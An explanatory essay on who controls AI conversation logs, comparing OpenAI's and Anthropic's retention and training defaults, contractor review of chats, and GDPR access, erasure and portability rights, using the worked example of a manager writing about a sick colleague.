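# Who should control human-AI conversation logs used for oversight and retraining

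## What a conversation log contains and who handles it

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and an AI system. It contains what the person typed and the model's replies, and usually much that the person never saw, such as hidden instructions, documents the software fetched and scores from safety filters. Chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude normally produce such logs, as do the products other companies build on the same models.

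Most logs pass through three parties. The user is the person who talks to the system. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to the user, such as an employer, a school or an app company. The developer (the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) is the company that trained the model and usually runs it. With a consumer chatbot, one company is both deployer and developer. A cloud host such as Amazon Web Services may sit between deployer and developer. People whom users talk about also appear in the log, without having agreed to anything.

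These parties want the log for three purposes. To monitor misuse, the developer's automated systems, and sometimes its staff, search conversations for signs of fraud, cyberattacks or weapons work. To investigate an incident, someone reconstructs what an AI system did before it caused harm. The developer also trains later models on conversations.

A rule that suits one use of conversation logs can harm another. Removing names and account numbers does little harm to training, because a model can learn from an anonymous exchange, but it would badly weaken monitoring. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse runs across many sessions and accounts, so its systems have to keep traffic for a while and look for connections within it. Deleting logs immediately protects users from leaks but leaves investigators very little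 to examine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) concedes this about zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. Requiring complete records would help investigators, but it would also create a store of private conversations that a developer might later want to train on.

### The parts of a log

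Suppose a team leader, Ana, asks a chatbot to help her write to Daniel, a colleague who has been off sick with depression since March. She wants to suggest that he come back part-time. She attaches his last email and lets the chatbot check her calendar for a meeting date. She sees her request, the attachment and a draft letter on her screen.

Before Ana's words, the model also received a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer or deployer writes and the user does not normally see. A system prompt can change answers a great deal. Ezell and colleagues recount how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone with only the visible chats would have seen the strange answers but not the instruction that caused them.

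The log may also contain the retrieved material (Daniel's email, the calendar entries, any web pages), the tool calls, which are requests the system sends to other programs, and the results of those calls. A layer of ordinary code, which developers call scaffolding, connects the model to those tools. It assembles the prompt, passes requests along and can keep its own logs. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Traces are valuable for explaining failures because they can show a false assumption or an explicit plan, although Ezell and colleagues caution that they do not always match the process that produced the answer. People outside the developer often cannot get these traces.

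Other records are linked to the conversation, including metadata such as the time, a session identifier and a location. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects account data such as a user's name, date of birth and payment details, along with the internet address and type of device. It also collects a history of the advertisements that people on its Free and Go plans view. If Ana clicks the thumbs-up button, she creates a feedback record, and under Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* the company stores the related conversation with the rating.

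Users are least likely to know about the safety scores. A classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, rates a conversation for possible violations of the developer's rules. Anthropic keeps these scores separately and, according to its *How long do you store my data?*, can hold them for years after deleting the flagged conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged Ana's message, Anthropic could still have the score after deleting the text that would show the mistake.

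### One message in four settings

**A consumer chatbot.** Ana writes from her personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI is both developer and deployer, so it holds nearly all the parts: the request, the email, her account and device data, and the results of its safety checks. Ana has the visible chat in her history, where she can delete it, and she can opt out of having OpenAI train on it. OpenAI also passes personal data to vendors for hosting, customer service and safety work, who handle it on OpenAI's instructions. If another company runs the calendar, that company has its own record of the request under its own terms. Such exchanges with other services are becoming more common as chatbots do more on users' behalf. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its consumer policy to describe what a connected service receives and what Claude gets back (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*).

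**A workplace account.** Now Ana's employer supplies the account and is the deployer. In its help page *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, OpenAI warns that the organisation's administrator may be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete the data in the account. The administrator may also choose to share the data with OpenAI for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data (OpenAI, 2026).

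The employer gets the log through a separate channel. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a service that gives conversation logs to authorised staff and can send the logs to software for legal discovery or for detecting data leaks. If Ana locks a chat with a PIN, the lock applies only inside ChatGPT, and the messages still reach the compliance logs. The employer can also continuously download the logs and keep its own copy for as long as its policies require. Daniel's diagnosis might then end up in legal discovery software from a vendor that neither he nor Ana has heard of.

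An employee's access to conversation logs depends on the plan and their job title. In ChatGPT Enterprise, only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, and being an administrator is not enough by itself. In ChatGPT Business, OpenAI tells customers that members cannot automatically see one another's history and that usage statistics do not give access to transcripts. OpenAI also warns that if an employee opens an account with a work email address and the employer later claims the company's internet domain, the administrator may gain these powers over the account's data.

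**An app built on an API.** Here Ana uses a letter-writing app from a small software firm. The firm has no model of its own, so the app sends her text to a developer through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software make requests of another. As the deployer, the firm writes the system prompt, keeps Ana's login details and probably saves her letters in its own database.

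The developer may hold two more records. OpenAI calls them abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, and application state, which is the data a feature must save to work, such as a conversation the app may resume later. OpenAI's customer is the software firm, and OpenAI may not know Ana's name unless the firm sends it or she types it. Ana may be unaware that OpenAI is involved. If the app also calls an outside tool through an MCP server, a standard type of connector between models and other services, the tool's operator keeps what it receives under its own policy.

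Anthropic requires customers to accept some data retention when they use its most capable models, with exemptions for certain eligible organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that where the retained data ends up depends on how the customer reaches the model. The data stays in Amazon's cloud if the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon offers models to its cloud customers, but Anthropic handles it if the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. A software firm choosing between these two products in Amazon's catalogue is therefore also choosing which company holds Ana's message, and Ana couldn't tell from her screen which one it was.

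**A model on the user's own machine.** Some developers publish the trained parameters of their models, and Ana can download one and run it on her laptop, which makes her both user and deployer. Her program saves its log, including the reasoning trace, on her own disk, where she can read or delete all of it. The model itself sends the developer nothing, though the program around it may send back usage reports, and web searches still leave the machine. Nobody else can compare her conversations with other people's to look for misuse, and an investigator would have to ask her for the record. Ezell and colleagues point out that even when a company hosts the agent, users know things the developer doesn't, such as which accounts they opened to the agent or which software libraries they had installed. They suggest that developers ask users to volunteer such details. With a local model, developers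 would have to ask for the entire log.

Daniel is in the record in all four settings. In a notice for people who are not registered users, Anthropic acknowledges that it may process their personal data incidentally. It lists rights they may have, including the rights to ask what data the company holds and to request deletion, and warns that these rights are limited. But Daniel does not know that the conversation took place, so he would not know to use them. A company can also receive his data without anyone mentioning him in a conversation. When a ChatGPT user connects a phone's address book, OpenAI uploads the entries, including those of people who do not use its services. The workplace account is probably the worst of the four for Daniel, because the people who can read about his depression work for his own employer.

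### Six powers over one log

Control over a conversation log includes at least six powers, and different parties can hold different ones over the same log. For example, a bank that uses Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can choose to keep the log in its own cloud storage and to have automated systems do all of Anthropic's review. Anthropic announced the scheme in September 2026, for release in phases from that autumn.

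| Power | What it means | Who holds it in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Keep the log on machines one controls | The bank, in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys |
| Read | See the contents, in person or by automated scan | The bank's staff, and Anthropic's automated systems |
| Delete | Destroy the log or part of it | The bank manages the storage, but monitoring needs a rolling window of recent traffic |
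| Disclose | Show the log to an outsider, such as a court or a regulator | The bank |
| Move | Copy the log to another system or supplier | The bank |
| Train on | Use the log to adjust a model | Anthropic, only with the bank's explicit permission |

Reading the log involves two separate powers, automated scanning and human review. Anthropic's systems scan the traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any alert to the bank. The bank's staff then investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to see the text. The bank employee who typed the message appears in the right-hand column only where the bank's internal rules give that person a power.

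A company can also store a log without being able to read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a comparable system, one version of which keeps the log on OpenAI's infrastructure but gives the customer the only keys that unlock it. OpenAI's staff would see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chose to share more. The exception is images that a filter marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review. OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when it published this in August 2026, so the preview is better evidence that such a system is technically possible than of how well it works.

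### Controllers and processors

Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. For its business products, Anthropic describes the customer as the controller, with the right to access and export what its users submit, and itself as a processor that follows the customer's instructions. For a personal Claude account, Anthropic is the controller. Its legal role therefore changes if Ana types the same sentence into her personal account instead of her business one.

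Processors also hire other companies to process data. In its contract terms for business customers, Anthropic calls any company it hires to process their personal data a "subprocessor". A single message can therefore have one controller and several companies handling it on the controller's behalf.

These roles match the six powers only loosely. A processor may store the entire log while the controller never looks at it. It also isn't always obvious who decided why the data is kept. When Anthropic makes retention a condition of using its strongest models, the business customer's agreement can formally count as the customer's instruction, even though Anthropic chose the purpose, which is to catch misuse of the model.

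The label matters in practice because the controller has to answer requests from the people in the data. Daniel would send a deletion request to the chatbot company if Ana wrote from her personal account, and to his employer if she wrote from her work account.

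## What service terms and default settings give each party

Ana accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) when she opened her personal ChatGPT account. Under these terms, a user keeps ownership of the "Input", which is what they type, and receives whatever rights OpenAI may have in the "Output", the model's reply. OpenAI may use both to run, develop and improve its services, enforce its rules, keep the services safe and comply with the law. So Ana owns her letter to Daniel, but OpenAI may store it, scan it for misuse and, unless she changes a setting, train on it.

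### What the ownership clause covers

The clause prevents OpenAI from claiming Ana's letter as its own work, which would matter a lot to a novelist or a software company. But it governs only the relationship between her and OpenAI, so it doesn't affect Daniel's claims to his own email. Elsewhere in the contract, Ana guarantees that she has all the rights and permissions needed to submit her input. If she had no right to paste in Daniel's email, she is responsible under the contract, not OpenAI.

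The clause also leaves out much of the log because it covers only input and output. It excludes safety scores, device data and usage history, and probably any reasoning trace that Ana never receives. She also may not use the output to develop a model that competes with OpenAI's, or collect it with automated tools.

OpenAI's *Business Terms* contain nearly the same ownership clause, but the customer in them is the organisation that signed up. So as far as OpenAI is concerned, the letter Ana drafts on her work account belongs to her employer.

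Account types, settings and retention schedules determine who holds most of the six powers over a log, and owning the text gives a party none of them. OpenAI can also change its terms. It promises consumers 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm them, but a user who disagrees with a change has to stop using the service.

### Defaults by type of account

Whether a company can train on a person's conversations depends mainly on the type of account they have. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, training is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not for business accounts. Organisations can choose to share their API data with OpenAI for one project or for all of them. A two-person firm on the Business plan is therefore excluded from training by default, while an individual paying for Pro has to opt out in the settings.

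The table compares OpenAI's terms as of late 2026 with the terms Anthropic announced in August 2025.

| Service | Training by default | How long the developer keeps content | What deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat | OpenAI removes the chat within 30 days, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | No | Up to 30 days, for safety | The chat never enters the user's history |
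| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No, unless the organisation opts in | Depends on the organisation's settings | The administrator may control it |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Abuse monitoring logs: normally up to 30 days. Saved data: varies by feature | Some features hold data until the customer deletes it |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes, unless the user declines | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training |
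| Claude for Work, Government and Education, and the API | The 2025 change does not apply | Depends on the commercial terms | Depends on the commercial terms |

The API entry covers several retention periods. OpenAI normally keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Data that a feature saves in order to work has a separate schedule. One way of requesting answers stores them for at least 30 days unless the software firm turns storage off. Another, built for long conversations, stores them until the firm deletes them. If the firm behind Ana's letter-writing app uses the second method and never deletes the data, copies of her letters could stay with OpenAI indefinitely.

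### Zero data retention contracts

API customers can get zero data retention from OpenAI if OpenAI approves their request and they accept extra requirements. OpenAI then leaves their prompts and answers out of its abuse monitoring logs and ignores any instruction from the customer's software to store a response. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps the content out of the abuse logs but still lets features save data. Under either option, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's rules and for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

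OpenAI can still store a firm's conversations under an approved zero data retention contract if the firm uses a feature that cannot work without saved data. It may also keep encrypted intermediate calculations on its machines for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on long prompts. The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies here too.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It must give written notice first, and may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Anthropic goes further and makes retention a general condition of using its most capable models. A hospital or law firm that promises its own clients zero retention therefore needs the developer's continued agreement to keep that promise.

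Consumers have no equivalent. The closest option is a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't use for training or show in the user's history but may keep for up to 30 days. If Ana saves one, it becomes a regular chat, and her usual settings apply.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. It then reversed that default. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, the change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including the programming tool Claude Code when used through those accounts. It did not apply to services under the commercial terms, including API use through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

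Existing Claude users saw a pop-up with the new terms and a training setting. The terms applied immediately to those who accepted. The others could wait until 8 October 2025, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. New users could choose when they signed up. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed.

One setting controlled both training and retention, so users could not allow training and choose a short retention period. Users who allowed training accepted five years' retention, compared with 30 days for those who declined. Users could still delete a conversation, which kept it out of future training, and could change the setting at any time.

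Anthropic gave two main reasons for asking to use people's chats. They would help it build more accurate detectors of scams and abuse, which would also flag fewer harmless conversations, and they would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The safety reason is a good one, since a detector trained on real scams ought to catch more of them, but it mostly supports keeping chats and training detectors on them. Anthropic could have asked for that permission separately from permission to train Claude.

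Anthropic presented the new arrangement as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could now use chats unless the user disabled the setting. The two descriptions differ partly in emphasis. Wheeler, writing for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, also noted that the move brought Anthropic into line with other large AI companies, whose similar defaults had already raised concerns about how much say users have.

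### How six developers' policies compare

The fullest comparison is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). It covers the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links to other policies, and opening a new account with each chatbot to find any documents shown to users. They labelled the passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law with additions for AI training, and a second team member checked each person's work.

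They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. They counted Anthropic among the six because it announced its change before they published. The table gives their findings for the four companies not covered above, as of May 2025.

| Chatbot | Training on chats by default | Opt-out | Retention | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Policies silent, but an on-screen notice allows it | Not specified | Some chats indefinitely | No separate rule for teenagers' chats |
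| Google Gemini | Yes | Yes, though the route is unclear | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36; three years for chats that staff review | Ages 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit | No separate rule for teenagers' chats |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes | Not indefinite for ordinary chats | No training on signed-in users under 18 |

In July 2026, Google announced that it would begin training by default on photos and other material people upload through Search, while letting them opt out, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*.

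King and colleagues judged that four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats. They included Google because it trains on the chats of teenagers who opt in. They inferred the practice at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI from the lack of any separate rule for minors, which is weaker evidence. OpenAI now lets a parent with a linked account decide whether it can train on their teenager's conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports a proposed class action from October 2026, which alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained on it.

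The study reliably shows what companies allow themselves to do, but not what they actually do. A policy saying that chats "may" be used to improve a model doesn't show how many chats are used in training or how well the company removes names first. King and colleagues generally read such wording as a yes unless the company ruled the practice out, which is sensible for a user deciding what to type but may overstate actual use. The study may also understate what companies do to protect privacy because, as King and colleagues acknowledge, a company may remove personal details without mentioning it in its policies.

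Some of their classifications are also inconsistent. Their summary table lists Google as offering an opt-out, but their text groups it with Meta as a company without a clear one. The table also lists Amazon as closed to teenagers, while the text describes it as open to them. The finding on training defaults is more reliable because it rests on written policy for every company except Amazon.

King and colleagues object to the default itself and want lawmakers to require opt-in. They argue that leaving a setting alone is poor evidence of consent because most people never change a default, especially when they cannot see what it does. Chatbots also draw out more information than search boxes do. Someone may tell a chatbot about an illness and how they got it, while a search would show only the name of the disease. King and colleagues also criticise OpenAI's label for the setting, "Improve the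 model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty about opting out.

Microsoft argues that a wider range of conversations helps Copilot serve more languages, regions and cultures. An opt-in rule would probably yield far fewer chats, and the people who opted in might not be representative. King and colleagues reply that this account leaves out the risks to users.

The objection to defaults is strongest against ChatGPT, where training is on by default and users have to find the setting to turn it off. It is weaker against Anthropic's treatment of existing users, who at least had to look at the question. A pop-up with neither answer preselected would meet most of the objection, though developers would get less data.

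### Exceptions that outlast a user's choice

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* commits the company only to leaving new conversations out of training after a user turns training off in ChatGPT, so earlier chats stay eligible. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting for training on the full environment the agent works in, which the ChatGPT setting does not affect.

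If a user opts out of training and the next day clicks thumbs-down because a draft sounds cold, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, which could include an email she attached. A separate clause in the terms for US users lets OpenAI use feedback without restriction or payment, while the equivalent clause in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* limits the purpose to providing, maintaining, developing and improving its services. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. There is a fair case for using feedback, since the user has chosen to report something, but few people who click a thumb would guess that they are sharing the whole conversation.

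A flag is harder to avoid, because writing a message is enough to cause one. Wheeler points out that Anthropic may still process content it has flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training. Developers need some exception of this kind, or a fraudster could escape scrutiny by changing a setting. But the exception also covers messages that a classifier flags by mistake, and the people who wrote them may never find out.

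When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it needs to keep the data for security or legal reasons or has already stripped the data of identifying details and separated it from the account. Deleting a chat also doesn't undo any training that has already used it.

Opting out of training does not stop a company from using a person's chats for other purposes, such as advertising. According to Axios, Meta can use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements across its services, although it excludes some sensitive subjects, such as health, politics and religion, from ad targeting.

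### Contractors who read the chats

Training on chats can involve people reading them. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human. These aims are reasonable and hard to pursue without human judgement.

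The contractors do not see usernames, but a summary of the user's saved "memories" may appear above the prompt, sometimes with hints about where the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI says a filter removes personal information before review, but acknowledges that sensitive details can still get through. If Ana's letter reached a reviewer, the filter might remove Daniel's name but leave in his depression, the date he went off sick and the plan for part-time work. A colleague could easily recognise him from those details, though a contractor probably could not.

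When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. Its current page about consumer data lists four reasons why authorised staff and outside providers may access chats: investigating abuse or security incidents, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Google's documents from May 2025, before the controversy, already disclosed human review. It is less clear whether a sentence on a help page is enough to inform users. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

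In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over the practice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. Cox's reporting supports the claim that people review chats, but not the claim that OpenAI deceived anyone.

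OpenAI would probably answer that users consented through its terms of use and privacy policy, which warn that prompts may go to third parties. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company argued this about the plaintiff in a different privacy case in August 2026. If courts accept that argument, a user's agreement at sign-up could cover a contractor reading the chat years later. Constantin doubts that it would be enough in Europe. The EU's top court ruled in September 2025 that a controller must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. That case concerned an EU banking authority, so Constantin is inferring that the ruling applies to OpenAI's contractors.

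In the United States, the contract may also keep a dispute from reaching a jury. Under OpenAI's terms, users agree to settle most disputes through individual arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they give up the right to join a class action. OpenAI also limits its liability, as far as the law allows, to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in question in the previous 12 months, so the limit for someone on the free plan is $100.

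## Whether a conversation log can be owned

The ownership clause in OpenAI's terms binds only Ana and OpenAI. To stop a stranger from copying her conversation, Ana would need a right that holds against everyone, which is roughly what lawyers mean by property.

Ordinary property law fits a conversation log badly. Someone who copies Ana's log, unlike someone who takes her bicycle, leaves her with the original, and she may never notice. English judges faced this problem in *Oxford v Moss* (1978), in which a student got hold of an exam paper before the exam, read it and meant to return it. They ruled that he had not stolen the questions, because confidential information was not property that a person could steal.

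Property also works best when it is clear who owns the thing. Ana wrote half of the conversation, a model that OpenAI built and runs wrote the other half, and much of it is about Daniel. Daniel could destroy Ana's draft if he owned the log, but he would have no say over a record of his own illness if she owned it. Selling the log and splitting the money, as co-owners of a house can do, wouldn't help, because Ana wants a copy, Daniel would want every copy gone, and OpenAI wants to learn from the text.

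### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright protects original expression, not facts. If Ana's request is more than a few routine words, she probably has copyright in it, or her employer does if she wrote it as part of her job. The same goes for Daniel and his email. But neither could use copyright to stop someone from repeating the fact that Daniel has depression.

The chatbot's draft letter may have no copyright owner. In the second part of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to make the user its author. Ana could claim copyright in the passages she rewrites herself. Although OpenAI transfers its rights in the rest to her, it may hold no copyright in that text.

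A developer with millions of logs might claim the EU's database right, which protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. In a 2004 case about British horse-racing lists, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating the data doesn't count towards that investment. A chatbot company creates one side of every conversation, so its claim is doubtful.

Trade secret law protects information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This can include a system prompt, or source code that an engineer pastes into a chat. Information about Daniel's depression does not qualify, because it is private but not commercially valuable. An employer that lets staff paste designs into personal chatbot accounts may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

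Companies can also cite trade secrets to avoid showing people their own data. The Court of Justice restricted this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit scoring. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A developer therefore could not withhold Ana's safety scores just by calling them trade secrets.

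### Access, erasure and portability

The GDPR gives rights to the people whom data is about, without settling who owns the data. One sentence can be about several people. If Ana writes "Daniel has been off sick since March, and I want him back part-time," she and Daniel can both have rights over it.

The right of access lets anyone ask a controller for a copy of their personal data and for an explanation of why it holds the data, who receives it and how long it will be kept. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice decided that an exam candidate's personal data included his answers and the examiner's comments on them. By the same reasoning, Ana's request should cover her prompts, any replies that relate to her and the safety scores on her messages, which are much like an examiner's comments.

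Ana may need a copy of the conversation even though she took part in it. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that a company gains power over its customers by remembering their shared history better than they do. They imagine a customer who contests a refused loan. The company quotes old conversations as evidence, and the customer has no record to check the quotes against. One remedy they propose is equal access to the record for both sides. Their paper is conceptual and tests none of this on real users, but workers have already used access rights in a similar way. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for data on how the company's systems matched, paid and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose much of it.

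Daniel can also ask for his data, if he ever learns of the chat. The controller would have to find the mentions of him in other people's conversations and give him those without exposing Ana. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a bank customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, but normally not their names. Redacting the copy would do little to protect Ana, because Daniel would know who wrote it.

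The right to erasure applies only on certain grounds, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent that its use relied on. A controller can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim. Ana can usually delete the conversation herself. Daniel's request would change Ana's conversation, so the controller would have to consider her interests as well. Removing his name, his email and the details of his illness would probably satisfy him and leave Ana most of her draft.

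**Portability.** A person can also get data in a machine-readable format and take it to a competing service. This right is narrower because it covers only data that the person "provided" and that the controller processes by automated means under a contract or with consent. In 2017 guidelines, European regulators read "provided" to include what a service observes, such as a search history, but not what it infers, such as a credit score. Under that reading, the right covers Ana's prompts and chat times but not her safety scores.

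The model's replies are harder to classify. Ana did not write them or, in the everyday sense, provide them. But she asked for them, and OpenAI did not work them out about her for its own purposes, as a lender does with a credit score. A chat history without the replies would also be nearly useless to another chatbot. Excluding the replies is closer to the text of the GDPR, while including them is closer to the purpose of portability. Legislators could settle the matter by naming the replies explicitly.

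### Who has to answer a request

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model does not itself store personal data. The commissioner concluded that a chatbot's deployer, not the model's developer, should answer requests, at least those about inputs and outputs. This works well for Ana's work account, where her employer is the controller and can retrieve the log.

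Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, object that the approach could leave nobody responsible for consumer chatbots. If Ana counts as the controller of her own prompts, the GDPR's "household exemption" for purely personal activities may free her from any duty to answer Daniel. If the developer is not responsible either, Daniel has nobody to ask. Moerel and Storm cite a 2024 report in which European regulators' ChatGPT Taskforce says that a company that opens a chatbot to the public must assume people will enter personal data. The company cannot shift its duties onto users, for example through a clause making them responsible for their inputs. The guarantee Ana gives in OpenAI's terms looks much like such a clause.

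Moerel and Storm are right about the danger, but the Hamburg position doesn't have to lead to it. OpenAI itself deploys ChatGPT, so Daniel can still write to OpenAI under a rule that deployers must answer. The household exemption also fits Ana poorly, because she manages Daniel and is writing about his return to work, which is hardly a private matter even on her own account. Daniel might also have a claim against their employer.

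The software firm behind the letter-writing app has to answer, and OpenAI, as its processor, has to help. But under the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why to use data becomes a controller for that use. If OpenAI, for its own reasons, keeps Ana's text to catch misuse, it may have to answer for that copy directly.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). None of the changes below is law yet. Negotiations start once the European Parliament has its own position, which is due in February according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

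A new Article 88bis would explicitly allow companies to process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. Developers often rely on this ground already (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), but lawyers have disputed whether the law allows it. The article would settle that dispute in the developers' favour, though people would keep a right to object to the processing.

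The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called a leaked September draft a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It objects that companies could use chats people wrote long ago, and data about people who never became their customers. People would lose the chance to be asked first, but "expropriation" suggests that they own this data, which they mostly don't. noyb also says that companies would automatically win any weighing of interests. That looks too strong for the October position, which still relies on the GDPR's ordinary legitimate-interest ground and so requires a company to weigh its interest against people's rights.

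The European Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that the same record might be personal data for one company but not for another. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states refused. Under a narrower definition, the GDPR might not have applied to logs without account names when the recipient couldn't work out who wrote them.

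The Commission's proposal could make access requests harder by letting a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. At present a person's motive hardly matters. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice decided that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them in order to sue the dentist. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases, including Uber's. It concluded that employers could resist a request by arguing that the worker was collecting evidence for a dispute. The study is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show that this argument would succeed.

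In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities questioned the limits on access, as noyb reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the authorities wanted any refusal to depend on abusive intention. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) moved in that direction by requiring the controller to demonstrate that intention. But it also listed requests meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abuse, which an employer facing a lawsuit would surely cite to refuse access.

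The same draft would excuse developers when sensitive data, such as health data, ends up in a training set by accident despite efforts to keep it out, but not when someone gives the data directly to an AI system already in use, as happened with Daniel's diagnosis.

### A nurse, a patient and four theories

None of this law settles who ought to have a claim to a log. Scholars have proposed several answers, and one case shows how they differ. Suppose a nurse, Grace, asks her hospital's chatbot whether two medicines could explain why her patient, Mr Reyes, is suddenly confused. She pastes in part of his notes and mentions that she gave one dose three hours late. The hospital pays for the chatbot, and an outside developer runs the model. Mr Reyes does not know about the conversation.

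### Payment for data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues object to technology companies treating data as a free by-product of people using their services. They would treat producing data as work that companies pay for. They suggest that users bargain through something like a trade union, because one user has no leverage over a large company. They also expect payment to improve the data, since unpaid users have little reason to make it good.

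The comparison with work suits chatbots well. OpenAI's contractors earn money for rating replies, and a user who clicks thumbs-down does a little of the same work unpaid. Payments to users might be tiny, though. If a developer shared $1 billion a year among 500 million users, each would get $2. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reply that data need not lose value as it accumulates, because larger amounts let systems learn harder tasks. That is a reason to expect the total value of the data to grow, but it does not make one ordinary chat worth much.

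If the hospital log were sold, the money would go to the wrong party. Grace typed the log, but the hospital already pays for her time and would probably claim the money. Mr Reyes did no work and would get nothing, although his illness makes the log valuable. The seller would also have a reason to leave more of Mr Reyes's notes in the log.

### Rights in co-generated data

The *ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2021) are a non-binding model for courts and legislators from the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, two bodies of judges, academics and practising lawyers. The Principles call data "co-generated" when several parties helped produce it, for example by being its subject, doing the activity it records or designing the software. Even without owning the data, each party may have a claim against whoever controls it to get access, stop a particular use, correct a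 mistake or, rarely, receive a share of the profits. The strength of the claim depends on how much the party contributed, why it wants the data, other people's interests, differences in bargaining power and the public interest.

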